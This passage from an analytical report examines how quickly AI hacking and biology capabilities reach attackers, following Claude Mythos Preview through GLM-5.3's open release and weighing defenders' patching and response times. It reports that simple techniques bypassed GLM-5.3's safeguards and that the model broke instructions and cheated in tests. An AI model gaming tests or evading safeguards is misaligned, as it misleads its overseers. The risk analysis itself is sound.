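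AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and it expects that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. Someone with unrestricted access to GPT-6.2 Astra might take a day or two to break into a network like this one.

### What attackers were doing by November 2026

If attackers could quickly use the abilities that tests measure, signs of it should have appeared during 2026, but for months there were few. Sceptics argue, according to Epoch AI, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks but caused no catastrophe when it launched. By late September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that on 3 November experts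 still saw no increase in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities.

Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combine hacking frameworks, which security testers originally developed for defence, with cheap open models or with access to closed models from illegal resellers. The most common framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

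The reports are compatible, because attackers can use AI more often without exploiting the newly discovered vulnerabilities. The NCSC saw attackers exploit no new weaknesses, and the frameworks' tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker lacked. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run. They were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

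Such evidence also arrives late. The NCSC published its finding more than two months after the rise began, so a month or two without a reported rise after a model's release is weak evidence that nobody is misusing it. GPT-5.5 is also a closed model with safeguards, so the lack of a reported rise after its launch may partly reflect how well those safeguards worked.

These attacks allow a rough estimate of *u* for ordinary criminals. GLM-5.2 appeared on 16 June and Kimi K3 on 27 July. If attackers relied mainly on these two models, they took between 1 and 3.5 months to put them to use. The NCSC has not named the models, and criminals may have used older ones, in which case *u* was longer.

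The Chinese state-linked group that Anthropic detected in September 2025 had already automated most of an intrusion, about a year before the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Part of that gap was the wait for cheap open-weight models and published frameworks, which a group able to build its own framework did not have to wait for.

### A laboratory trial with novices

In biology, the best evidence on usable ability comes from tests of people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the laboratory trial that CSIS summarised, the largest public randomised trial of its kind. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to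 have the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 to have the internet alone.

The participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a standard laboratory virus as a stand-in for a dangerous one. The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had submitted them.

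Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or raising it by a factor of 2.6.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. With the completion rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result rules out a very large effect but is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

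The more detailed results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues devised this analysis because completion rates were low, so it carries less weight than the outcome they registered in advance.

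Participants had the most trouble getting correct answers about assembling DNA. The models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice cannot easily spot such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

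The trial could overstate or understate the danger. A real attempt would be harder because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to buy materials without attracting attention, and never had to join the separate tasks into one project. But a determined person would not stop after eight weeks or study only during supervised sessions. Newer models are also better, and Hong and colleagues mention specialised ones that make fewer errors in the sequence work that caused so much trouble.

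### Biology tasks done on a computer

The same kind of help makes a much larger difference on computer-based tasks than in lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of biology problems done on a computer, with up to 13 hours allowed for the most demanding. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also outperformed experts who had only the internet.

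The lower bound of that interval, 2.63, is just above the upper bound of the laboratory trial's interval for a typical task, 2.62. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison is loose. But it fits the individual results, which suggest that models that beat PhD-level experts on written questions can bring a novice close to expert level on written tasks and still help little in the laboratory.

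AI models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping. On paper, then, the user sometimes limited the result, and an agent that does the whole task would remove that limit. In a laboratory, somebody still has to do the work by hand unless machines can do it.

### How long real use lags behind tests

The case for a long lag is strongest for attacks that depend on physical work. Better answers from a model don't provide materials, equipment or practical skill, and one wrong step in a plan can set an attacker back weeks. Hacking tests also cover only the start of an attack, as Commey noted, and a criminal still has to turn access into money. For much of 2026, models passed one hacking test after another without any visible surge in attacks. On this view, evaluators measure the easy part of an attack, and society has much more time than their results imply.

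This objection is weaker now that agents do many of the remaining steps. They write the scripts, recover from errors, move through a network and, on Zero Energy, invent methods when the familiar ones fail. Criminals already know how to make money from a break-in without AI. They also don't have to beat a well-defended company, because agents can easily search for a badly defended one. The objection now rests mostly on detection, which protects only organisations that can react.

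The reply is largely convincing for hacking, especially since the autumn's attacks, but weaker for biology. Automated laboratories could eventually take over some of the manual work, and Hong and colleagues name them as a reason not to treat their trial as a worst case. But a novice would need access to such a laboratory, and its owner could refuse an order or report it. Better written advice may still remove the last obstacle for somebody who already has the skills and equipment.

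### A range for u

The ranges in the table are rough judgements, and the first two have the most evidence behind them. The hacking figures are for targets with ordinary security and no team that responds around the clock.

| Domain | Actor | *u* | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | State agency or professional group with its own scaffold | 1 day to 4 weeks | can put a new model into tools it already has |
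| Hacking | Ordinary criminals using published frameworks | 1 to 4 months | AI-assisted attacks rose soon after the summer's open releases |
| Hacking | Novice | 3 to 12 months | has to wait for a tool that is easy to install and run |
| Biology | Trained specialist with a laboratory | 3 to 12 months | advice is useful at once, but the practical work is slow |
| Biology | Novice | 2 years or more | needs materials, equipment and manual skill that AI has not been shown to replace |

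*u* is longer against well-monitored targets, but nobody has measured it. NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 notice, reports an official expectation of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

The time ranges for hacking will probably shorten. Once somebody publishes a framework that works with one open-weight model, users can often switch to the next model with little effort, so ordinary criminals may soon need only weeks to put a new model's hacking abilities to use. In biology, a new model does not shorten the time needed to equip a laboratory or learn to keep cells alive.

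## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3: one interval followed from start to end

The estimates so far come from many different models and tests. For one ability, building working exploits with little human help, there are dates for nearly every step between the first use of Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3, an open-weight rival from the Chinese company Z.ai.

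### February to April: internal use and a restricted release

Anthropic employees started using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the public learned of the model through a leak on 26 March. According to Mantell and Stewart, partners in Project Glasswing received the model in late March. Some defenders were therefore already searching their software when Anthropic announced the model and the project on 7 April.

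About 50 organisations took part at first, with up to $100 million in credits for running the model. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale because it feared that attackers would use such models to attack the software behind banks, hospitals, transport and power supplies, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The model had already found a set of flaws in Linux that together gave full control of a machine, and developers have since fixed them.

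Mythos Preview's main advance was in building exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test this skill, and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. In curl, a data-transfer program that had been heavily audited and already scanned by other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Elsewhere, companies found far more flaws than before, but they also spent far more on the search.

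The Week's *AI arms race* reports that Anthropic confirmed it was investigating how a group of users had gained "unauthorised access" to Mythos Preview through an outside supplier. If those users count as actors of concern, the warning interval ended while the model was still officially limited to defenders.

### April to June: other closed models

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. AISI counts the two models' April advances among the largest it has observed in hacking. The models looked equal on some benchmarks, but Epoch AI found two reasons to doubt that they were equally capable. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the version partners received in April was much stronger. Several of the benchmarks were also too easy for both models to show a difference. On Epoch AI's combined index, GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead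 of the trend.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, describes adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

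A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic put a model of this class on general sale. *Anthropic Offers Mythos Upgrade for Cyber Partners and a ‘Safe’ Version* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were both more capable than Mythos Preview. Security partners got Mythos 5, and everyone else got Fable 5, whose safeguards block hacking requests. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the US government restricted both models to citizens in mid-June, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5.

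Meanwhile, OpenAI was making GPT-5.5-Cyber, its version for security work, more capable and less restrictive. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that by 23 June it outperformed Mythos 5 on important benchmarks. So within eleven weeks of the April announcement, at least two companies had closed models at about this level.

### August and September: GLM-5.3

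Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because it considered the model very good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise, but the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model's hacking ability developed faster than expected. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which anyone could download from 16 June, and all of its gains came from further training. Its scores on tests of exploitation were more than double those of GLM-5.2. The training therefore added a large amount of ability to weights that were already public, although most criminal groups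 could not afford to do such training themselves.

Z.ai presented the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos. Baptista and Chen report that the company believes open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August by warning about open-weight models with hacking skills so close to those of the best models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

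Z.ai released the weights after the two-week hold, which puts the release at about 28 August. The licence lets anyone use and modify the weights. CAISI published an assessment of the model's hacking ability on 17 September, and Anthropic published its own on 29 September. Both came too late to warn anyone about the release, but they helped establish how capable a model attackers could now download.

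### Several intervals from one case

The table gives the time in weeks from each possible start to three possible ends. The last column uses the estimate that ordinary criminals need one to four months to put a downloaded model to use.

| People learn of the ability, or get the model | Fable 5 goes on sale, 9 June | GLM-5.3's weights appear, about 28 August | Ordinary criminals are ready, late September to late December |
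|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's employees use an early version, 24 February | 15 | 26 | 31 to 44 |
| First partners get the model and the public learns of it from the leak, about 26 March | 11 | 22 | 27 to 40 |
| Anthropic announces it, 7 April | 9 | 20 | 25 to 38 |
| About 150 more organisations join Glasswing, 2 June | 1 | 12 | 17 to 30 |
| Z.ai announces GLM-5.3, 14 August | −9 | 2 | 6 to 19 |
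| CAISI publishes its assessment, 17 September | −14 | −3 | 2 to 15 |
| Anthropic publishes its assessment, 29 September | −16 | −5 | 0 to 13 |

For most defenders, the most useful figure is the 20 weeks (4.7 months) between the April announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. During that time, they knew the ability existed, and criminals could not yet download a model that had it. A professional group with its own scaffold might have needed only days after the release to use the ability, so the interval for such a group would have been barely longer than 20 weeks.

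The other figures are also correct, but they apply to different people. A power company that joined Glasswing in June had known about the ability since April, but it had only 12 weeks with the model before attackers could download a similar one. Someone who ignored the news about closed models and waited for a warning about GLM-5.3 itself had two weeks' warning. The first column matters only for attackers who could get past Fable 5's safeguards. For attackers who could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards, the interval ended in April, at most about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

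The amount of warning also depends on the ability. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Mythos at finding one common type of flaw in web applications. For that task, the public had only ten weeks between the April announcement and GLM-5.2's appearance on 16 June. However, Mythos Preview had stood out for its ability to exploit flaws.

A forecaster in April would probably have expected a longer interval. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so ordinary progress would have brought a closed model to its level around November and an open-weight model some months later. In June, Anthropic forecast that many companies would have such models in 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 took less than three, but one release does not refute a forecast about many companies. Both comparisons assume that GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos Preview.

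### Is GLM-5.3 as capable as Mythos Preview?

The strongest evidence that GLM-5.3 is comparable to Claude Mythos Preview comes from attempts to build complete exploits. In Anthropic's assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare the two models directly and conclude that GLM-5.3 also has strong abilities of this kind. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

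Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting models like GLM-5.3, so it has reasons to emphasise how dangerous the model is. But it also has a reason not to concede that a cheaper rival has caught up. Two government institutes support parts of its account. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in hacking, though this does not establish that it equals Mythos Preview. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

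On ExploitBench, a score slightly more than double GLM-5.2's would be about 50%, still well below the leading American models' 76.2%. But the benchmark gives credit for partial progress, so models with quite different average scores can complete a similar number of exploits.

Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 lags closed models by six to seven months. He is probably counting back from October, because counting from August would put GLM-5.3 level with Claude Opus 4.6, which CAISI had already found GLM-5.2 to equal. If he is counting from October, the estimate puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from late March to late April. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in the middle of that range, so the estimate doesn't settle whether GLM-5.3 matched it or fell just short.

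Z.ai's headline score is less informative. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Fable 5, according to Axios. CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger known vulnerabilities from a description. Epoch AI considers the benchmark essentially saturated and notes that Mythos Preview had nearly reached its ceiling by April, so a high score no longer separates the strongest models.

The security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multi-stage attacks, but in separate tests the model broke its instructions and cheated to get correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Cheating can inflate a test score, and a model that ignores instructions is also less dependable for an attacker.

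GLM-5.3 was probably close to Mythos Preview at building exploits by late August, but the evidence that it was as close on long attacks against whole networks is weaker. AISI calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to perform at the level of Mythos 5 on AISI's newer cyber ranges, and Mythos 5 is only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. If a model must also match Mythos Preview on long attacks, the public's interval may have lasted about seven months, from the April announcement until Kimi's weights appeared in early November.

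### What defenders did with the time

Glasswing's partners found vulnerabilities quickly. By 22 May, they had together found more than 10,000 that they or the model rated high or critical, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

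Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 the partners had repaired, but there are signs that the number was substantial. The security company Palo Alto Networks shipped more than five times as many patches as usual in one release, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 major software makers and open-source projects made public, and found 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May.

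Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself and published figures for each stage of the work.

| Stage reached by 22 May | High- or critical-severity vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported them | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| They proved to be real | 1,587 |
| They proved to be real and this severe | 1,094 |
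| Anthropic had told the maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

The rows do not form a perfect sequence, because Anthropic sent 175 of the 530 reports unchecked at the request of some maintainers. Even so, the bottleneck is clearly patching. Mythos Preview was right about nine times in ten that a flaw existed, but maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they were also dealing with many poor AI-generated ones.

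Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. But 86% of these flaws are still open, so the average presumably covers only those already patched, and it will rise as maintainers fix the harder ones. Z.ai's two-week hold would therefore have been barely long enough to patch a typical easy flaw, even if a partner had found it on the first day.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts 1,596 flaws disclosed to open-source maintainers by 22 May and 97 confirmed patches, or 6%. This count appears to include less serious flaws, which would explain why the rate is lower than Anthropic's 14%. The Alliance adds that the patches amount to less than 1% of the 10,000 flaws Glasswing had found. That comparison is misleading, because the partners found most of those flaws in their own software and could fix them without telling anyone.

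In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier found it suspicious that almost nothing had been patched and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's evidence partly supports him on that point. However, Epoch AI also says Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter, both of which save people time.

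Some of the delay is deliberate, because researchers by convention wait 90 days after discovering a flaw before they publish it, or about 45 days after a patch appears, so that developers can fix the flaw and users can install the patch. In May, Anthropic was still early in that period and expected many more patches soon. It may also have missed some existing patches, since maintainers do not always announce them.

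Under the 90-day convention, a flaw discovered after 30 May could still have been within its 90 days, and unpatched, when GLM-5.3's weights came out. Defenders therefore had less than eight of the 20 weeks between the April announcement and the open release to find flaws that would reach their normal publication date before the weights were available. As of 22 May, Anthropic had not yet reported 827 confirmed serious vulnerabilities to anyone who could fix them.

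Companies repaired their own code faster. In the spring, Anthropic began selling Claude Security, a tool based on its public models. In its first three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. This suggests that much of the delay came from passing reports between organisations and waiting for volunteers, which a better model does not fix. On 2 June, Anthropic said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to disclosing and repairing them.

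Access was also limited. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but by June it had offered Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations. Z.ai's argument for open release is strongest here, because thousands of small teams could use a model this capable only once somebody published one.

### The dispute over the open release

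Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards "significantly increase" the hacking capabilities available to malicious actors. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. They acknowledge that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3 too. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports no refusals from GLM-5.3 when it was used to attack Firefox in an experiment.

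These bypass rates matter most for novices and for people who use GLM-5.3 through a hosting company. A skilled group can undo the refusal training, so Z.ai could have kept the ability from such a group only by withholding the weights or making the model less capable.

Anthropic's claim is about what attackers can do, while Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, asked how much harm had followed. In a post that Blanco dates to 6 October, Lambert accepted that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos, but saw little public evidence that much had changed more than a month after its weights were released. He went further and concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but that they would have looked like existing trends speeding up.

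Lambert was responding to warnings he considered exaggerated. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if the model reached criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that the consequences of such abilities spreading could be severe. Lambert thought that people who gave such warnings about open-weight models had made a testable prediction, and that the early evidence was against them.

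That test has two problems. Lambert's post appeared 39 days after the weights were released, when many ordinary criminals would still have been learning to use the model. It also appeared weeks before the NCSC reported that AI-driven attacks had risen since September. The rise was probably under way when Lambert wrote, but the public could not see it.

The other problem is inferring what an April release would have done from what happened after the August one. When GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had spent nearly five months looking for flaws with Mythos Preview and other models. Mozilla had fixed its 271 flaws, and large software makers had been shipping patches at unusual rates. An open release in April would have given attackers the same ability before most of that work was done. A quiet September could therefore mean either that the ability was never very dangerous or that the defenders'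 head start worked.

Lambert has a partial answer in the patching figures. If open-source maintainers were still as far behind in August as in May, attackers had plenty of unrepaired flaws to exploit, and the head start cannot fully explain the calm. The argument therefore depends heavily on how far maintainers had caught up by August, which cannot be determined from Anthropic's May figures.

### The disclosures of October 2026

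In the second half of October, developers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began to call the month "Black October". One of the flaws became known as PHP2Shell, and others affected GitLab, a service where programmers store and manage code. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after hackers were suspected of stealing billions. The specialists companies call in after a break-in were reportedly overstretched.

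On 30 October, Lambert (2026) returned to the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Lambert still largely stood by it, but was nervous about it and admitted to not being a cybersecurity expert. Lambert wrote that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for what was coming, and now described it as a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. In the revised post, Lambert also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had spoken of a new period of instability without predicting catastrophe.

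Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as fine. Lambert distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing, and as of October only the first had happened. Someone who already expected a difficult period could call that fine, but a hospital administrator who had to install emergency updates every few days might disagree.

The October disclosures are good evidence that people were finding serious vulnerabilities much faster than before. AI very probably contributed, because the number of published flaws had been climbing since Glasswing's partners started work in the spring, and several of those partners credited the models. Lambert's post does not show which models, if any, found the flaws disclosed that month, or whether defenders or attackers found them first.

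A wave of disclosures can also mean that defenders are working well, rather than that attacks are increasing, because developers usually publish a vulnerability once they have a repair. Lambert interprets the strain on emergency teams this way. The timing fits too, since flaws that defenders discovered in July would become public in October under the 90-day convention. Defenders would have found those flaws without GLM-5.3, because its weights were not yet out in July.

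The Binance theft would be real harm if confirmed, but Lambert reports no evidence that AI played a part in it. Lambert also points out that thieves were stealing from cryptocurrency companies on a large scale long before these models existed.

The attacks that the NCSC reported are better evidence that AI played a part, and they exploited known weaknesses. In April, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) had predicted a rise in attacks on known but unpatched vulnerabilities. The reported attacks are closer to that prediction than to the fear that criminals would soon be finding and exploiting thousands of new flaws. The NCSC has not named the models behind the attacks, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the attacks GLM-5.3 made possible.

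## How long defences take and what could lengthen the warning

The attacks that the NCSC reported in November 2026 exploited known weaknesses, so many victims could probably have protected themselves by repairing them sooner. The last premise in the argument for relying on evaluations is that the warning interval is longer than the time defenders need to respond, which depends partly on how fast they make repairs. Repair times can be compared with the 20 weeks between Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

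### How long organisations take to install fixes

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already exploited, which gives organisations good reason to fix these first. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that the median time to patch a catalogued flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43 in a year, according to a study of more than 13,000 organisations by the telecommunications company Verizon. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, so the 43 days presumably describe only the flaws they did fix.

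The security company Qualys, which supplied Verizon with data, counts each copy of a flaw separately. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) puts the median time from detecting a copy to repairing it at nine days. The two medians probably differ because an organisation has to repair every affected machine before it has fully dealt with a flaw, and some machines take much longer than others. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of the copies were still unrepaired, and 9% had no prospect of early repair.

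Organisations repaired more copies than ever in 2025, but the number of copies in Qualys's records had grown from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can keep up. Qualys sells such tools and would benefit from that conclusion, but others have reached a similar diagnosis. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that reports of flaws are multiplying while the capacity to fix them stagnates, and that the backlog has forced some vulnerability-reporting programmes to close. If defenders use a longer warning only to find more flaws, they may lengthen this backlog.

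Suppose a partner in Project Glasswing found a flaw on 7 April, the day of the announcement, and the developer took the full 90 days allowed by convention to publish a fix. An organisation that needed another 43 days to install it would have been protected on 18 August, ten days before attackers could download GLM-5.3. If the partner had found the flaw two weeks later, the same organisation would have been protected four days too late. Many developers publish fixes in much less than 90 days, but many organisations take longer than 43 days to install them.

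Automatic updates are much faster. Microsoft's Autopatch service typically offers an update to 90% of an organisation's enrolled computers within seven days and forces a restart on day 11, according to *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026).

### Exploits built from published fixes

When a developer publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then attack everyone who has not yet updated. This used to take experts weeks. Xiao and colleagues mention a 2020 analysis of 25 vulnerabilities, 16 of which took attackers a month or more to exploit. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft had published the fix.

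Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how much AI shortens the time it takes to turn a published security fix into a working exploit. They gave Mythos Preview 18 fixes for the part of Firefox that runs web-page code. The model built working exploits for eight of them in roughly 12 hours, and the first took less than an hour. The median time between publishing these fixes and releasing them to users had been 19 days. The model also built eight exploits from 21 fixes for Windows, whose source code is not public, at an average cost of about $2,000. The Firefox test used only one component of the browser, so it was easier than attacking a real user.

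Ament and colleagues tested the complete Firefox browser in October 2026, using GLM-5.3. The model turned fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working exploits for all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing and took no more than 48 hours. Six out of six is not directly comparable with eight out of 18, because a release contains many fixes and an attacker needs only one that works.

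The experiment has limits. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on preparation and testing before they could attack Firefox so cheaply, and they spent about as much again on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a separate flaw. Mozilla repaired it on 27 October after the researchers reported it, so repeating the attacks should be harder.

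For flaws like these, defenders have days rather than months after the developer publishes the fix. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates weekly, so a published fix waits three and a half days on average for the next release, which is longer than GLM-5.3 needed. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship them. That would help less with closed-source programs, because a model can work from the finished program alone, as Mythos Preview has done.

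Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before a patch exists. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Google's researchers measured an average of 63 days from patch to exploitation in 2018 and −1 day in 2024. The estimate for 2025 is −7 days, which Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* interprets as routine exploitation before a patch exists. The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few early attacks can pull it down. Most of the fall came before AI models could write good exploits. Even so, faster patching alone cannot protect organisations from attacks that come before the patch, so they also have to detect intruders and limit what they can reach.

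### Industrial systems, biology and new laws

Factories, power stations and hospitals often cannot install a fix within days. Xiao and colleagues explain that industrial and medical devices may have fixed maintenance windows, guarantees of continuous operation, or built-in software that only the manufacturer can change. NIST's guide to securing industrial systems lists the typical life of their components as 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment. An operator that replaces equipment only when it wears out would therefore take many times longer than one warning interval to replace it.

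In biology, one defence is for companies that sell custom DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. US government guidance from October 2023 gave these companies three years to start checking sequences as short as 50 units of genetic code, down from 200. In April 2024 the White House published a screening framework for federally funded research, due to take effect a year later. In May 2025, days after it was due to take effect, a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace it. So even a rule based on existing technology can take one to three years to apply, and then change before it has had much effect.

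Vaccines take about as long at best. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December, almost 11 months later. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days. But developers can't design a specific vaccine until they know the pathogen. If a test shows that an AI model can help people make viruses, developers can use the warning to prepare factories and general methods, but most of the 11 months of work could still start only after an outbreak.

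Legislators are slower still when they disagree. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with many duties applying later. California's SB 53 took about a year from introduction to entry into force, but the governor had vetoed an earlier bill on the same subject in 2024. So if a government starts drafting a law when a model crosses a capability threshold, open-weight models will usually have crossed it too before the law is finished.

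| Defence | How long it takes | Within 20 weeks? |
|---|---|---|
| Windows updates through Autopatch | 7 days to reach 90% of computers | yes |
| Firefox fixes in early 2026 | median of 19 days from publication to release | yes |
| Patching a catalogued flaw across an organisation | median of 43 days, if the organisation finishes | often |
| Developing a vaccine | 11 months for COVID-19, with a target of 100 days | not yet |
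| Passing an AI law | 1 year in California, more than 3 in the EU | no |
| Bringing in DNA-screening rules | 1 to 3 years | no |
| Replacing industrial equipment | 10 to 15 years | no |

The fifth premise is therefore reasonable for software that updates itself and for organisations that patch quickly. It fails for the slowest defences, and would still fail if the open-weight lag doubled. The people responsible for those defences have to start work before a test shows that a dangerous ability exists.

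### Testing for precursor abilities

Developers can give themselves more notice by testing for precursors. Karnofsky suggests working backwards from limit evals to cheaper tests that any model able to pass the limit evals should also pass. Once models begin to pass these cheaper tests, the developer should start preparing. He thinks such commitments are most useful when the protective measures need a lot of advance work.

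Early company policies set fixed intervals for repeating the tests. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required a new round after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and OpenAI's first framework required one after every doubling. At Epoch AI's central estimate of 50-fold growth a year, effective compute doubles in about two months and quadruples in just over four months.

Anthropic also planned a safety margin, designing its tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model reaches the warning level just after one round of tests. The next round comes after a fourfold increase, which leaves a 1.5-fold increase before the model reaches the dangerous level. At today's pace, that increase takes about five weeks, less than the 43 days a typical organisation needs to patch a catalogued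 flaw.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers not yet at the frontier, requires a developer to repeat the tests after a fourfold increase or six months, whichever comes first. The time limit is meant to catch gains from better elicitation. Before training a leading model further, the developer must also argue that the next stage will not cross a danger threshold without the necessary protection, and an outside reviewer must approve that argument.

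The template does less for the public. The developer has to publish its report on a model's abilities within two weeks of both approving the report and releasing the model commercially, so it could follow the template exactly and tell defenders nothing before release.

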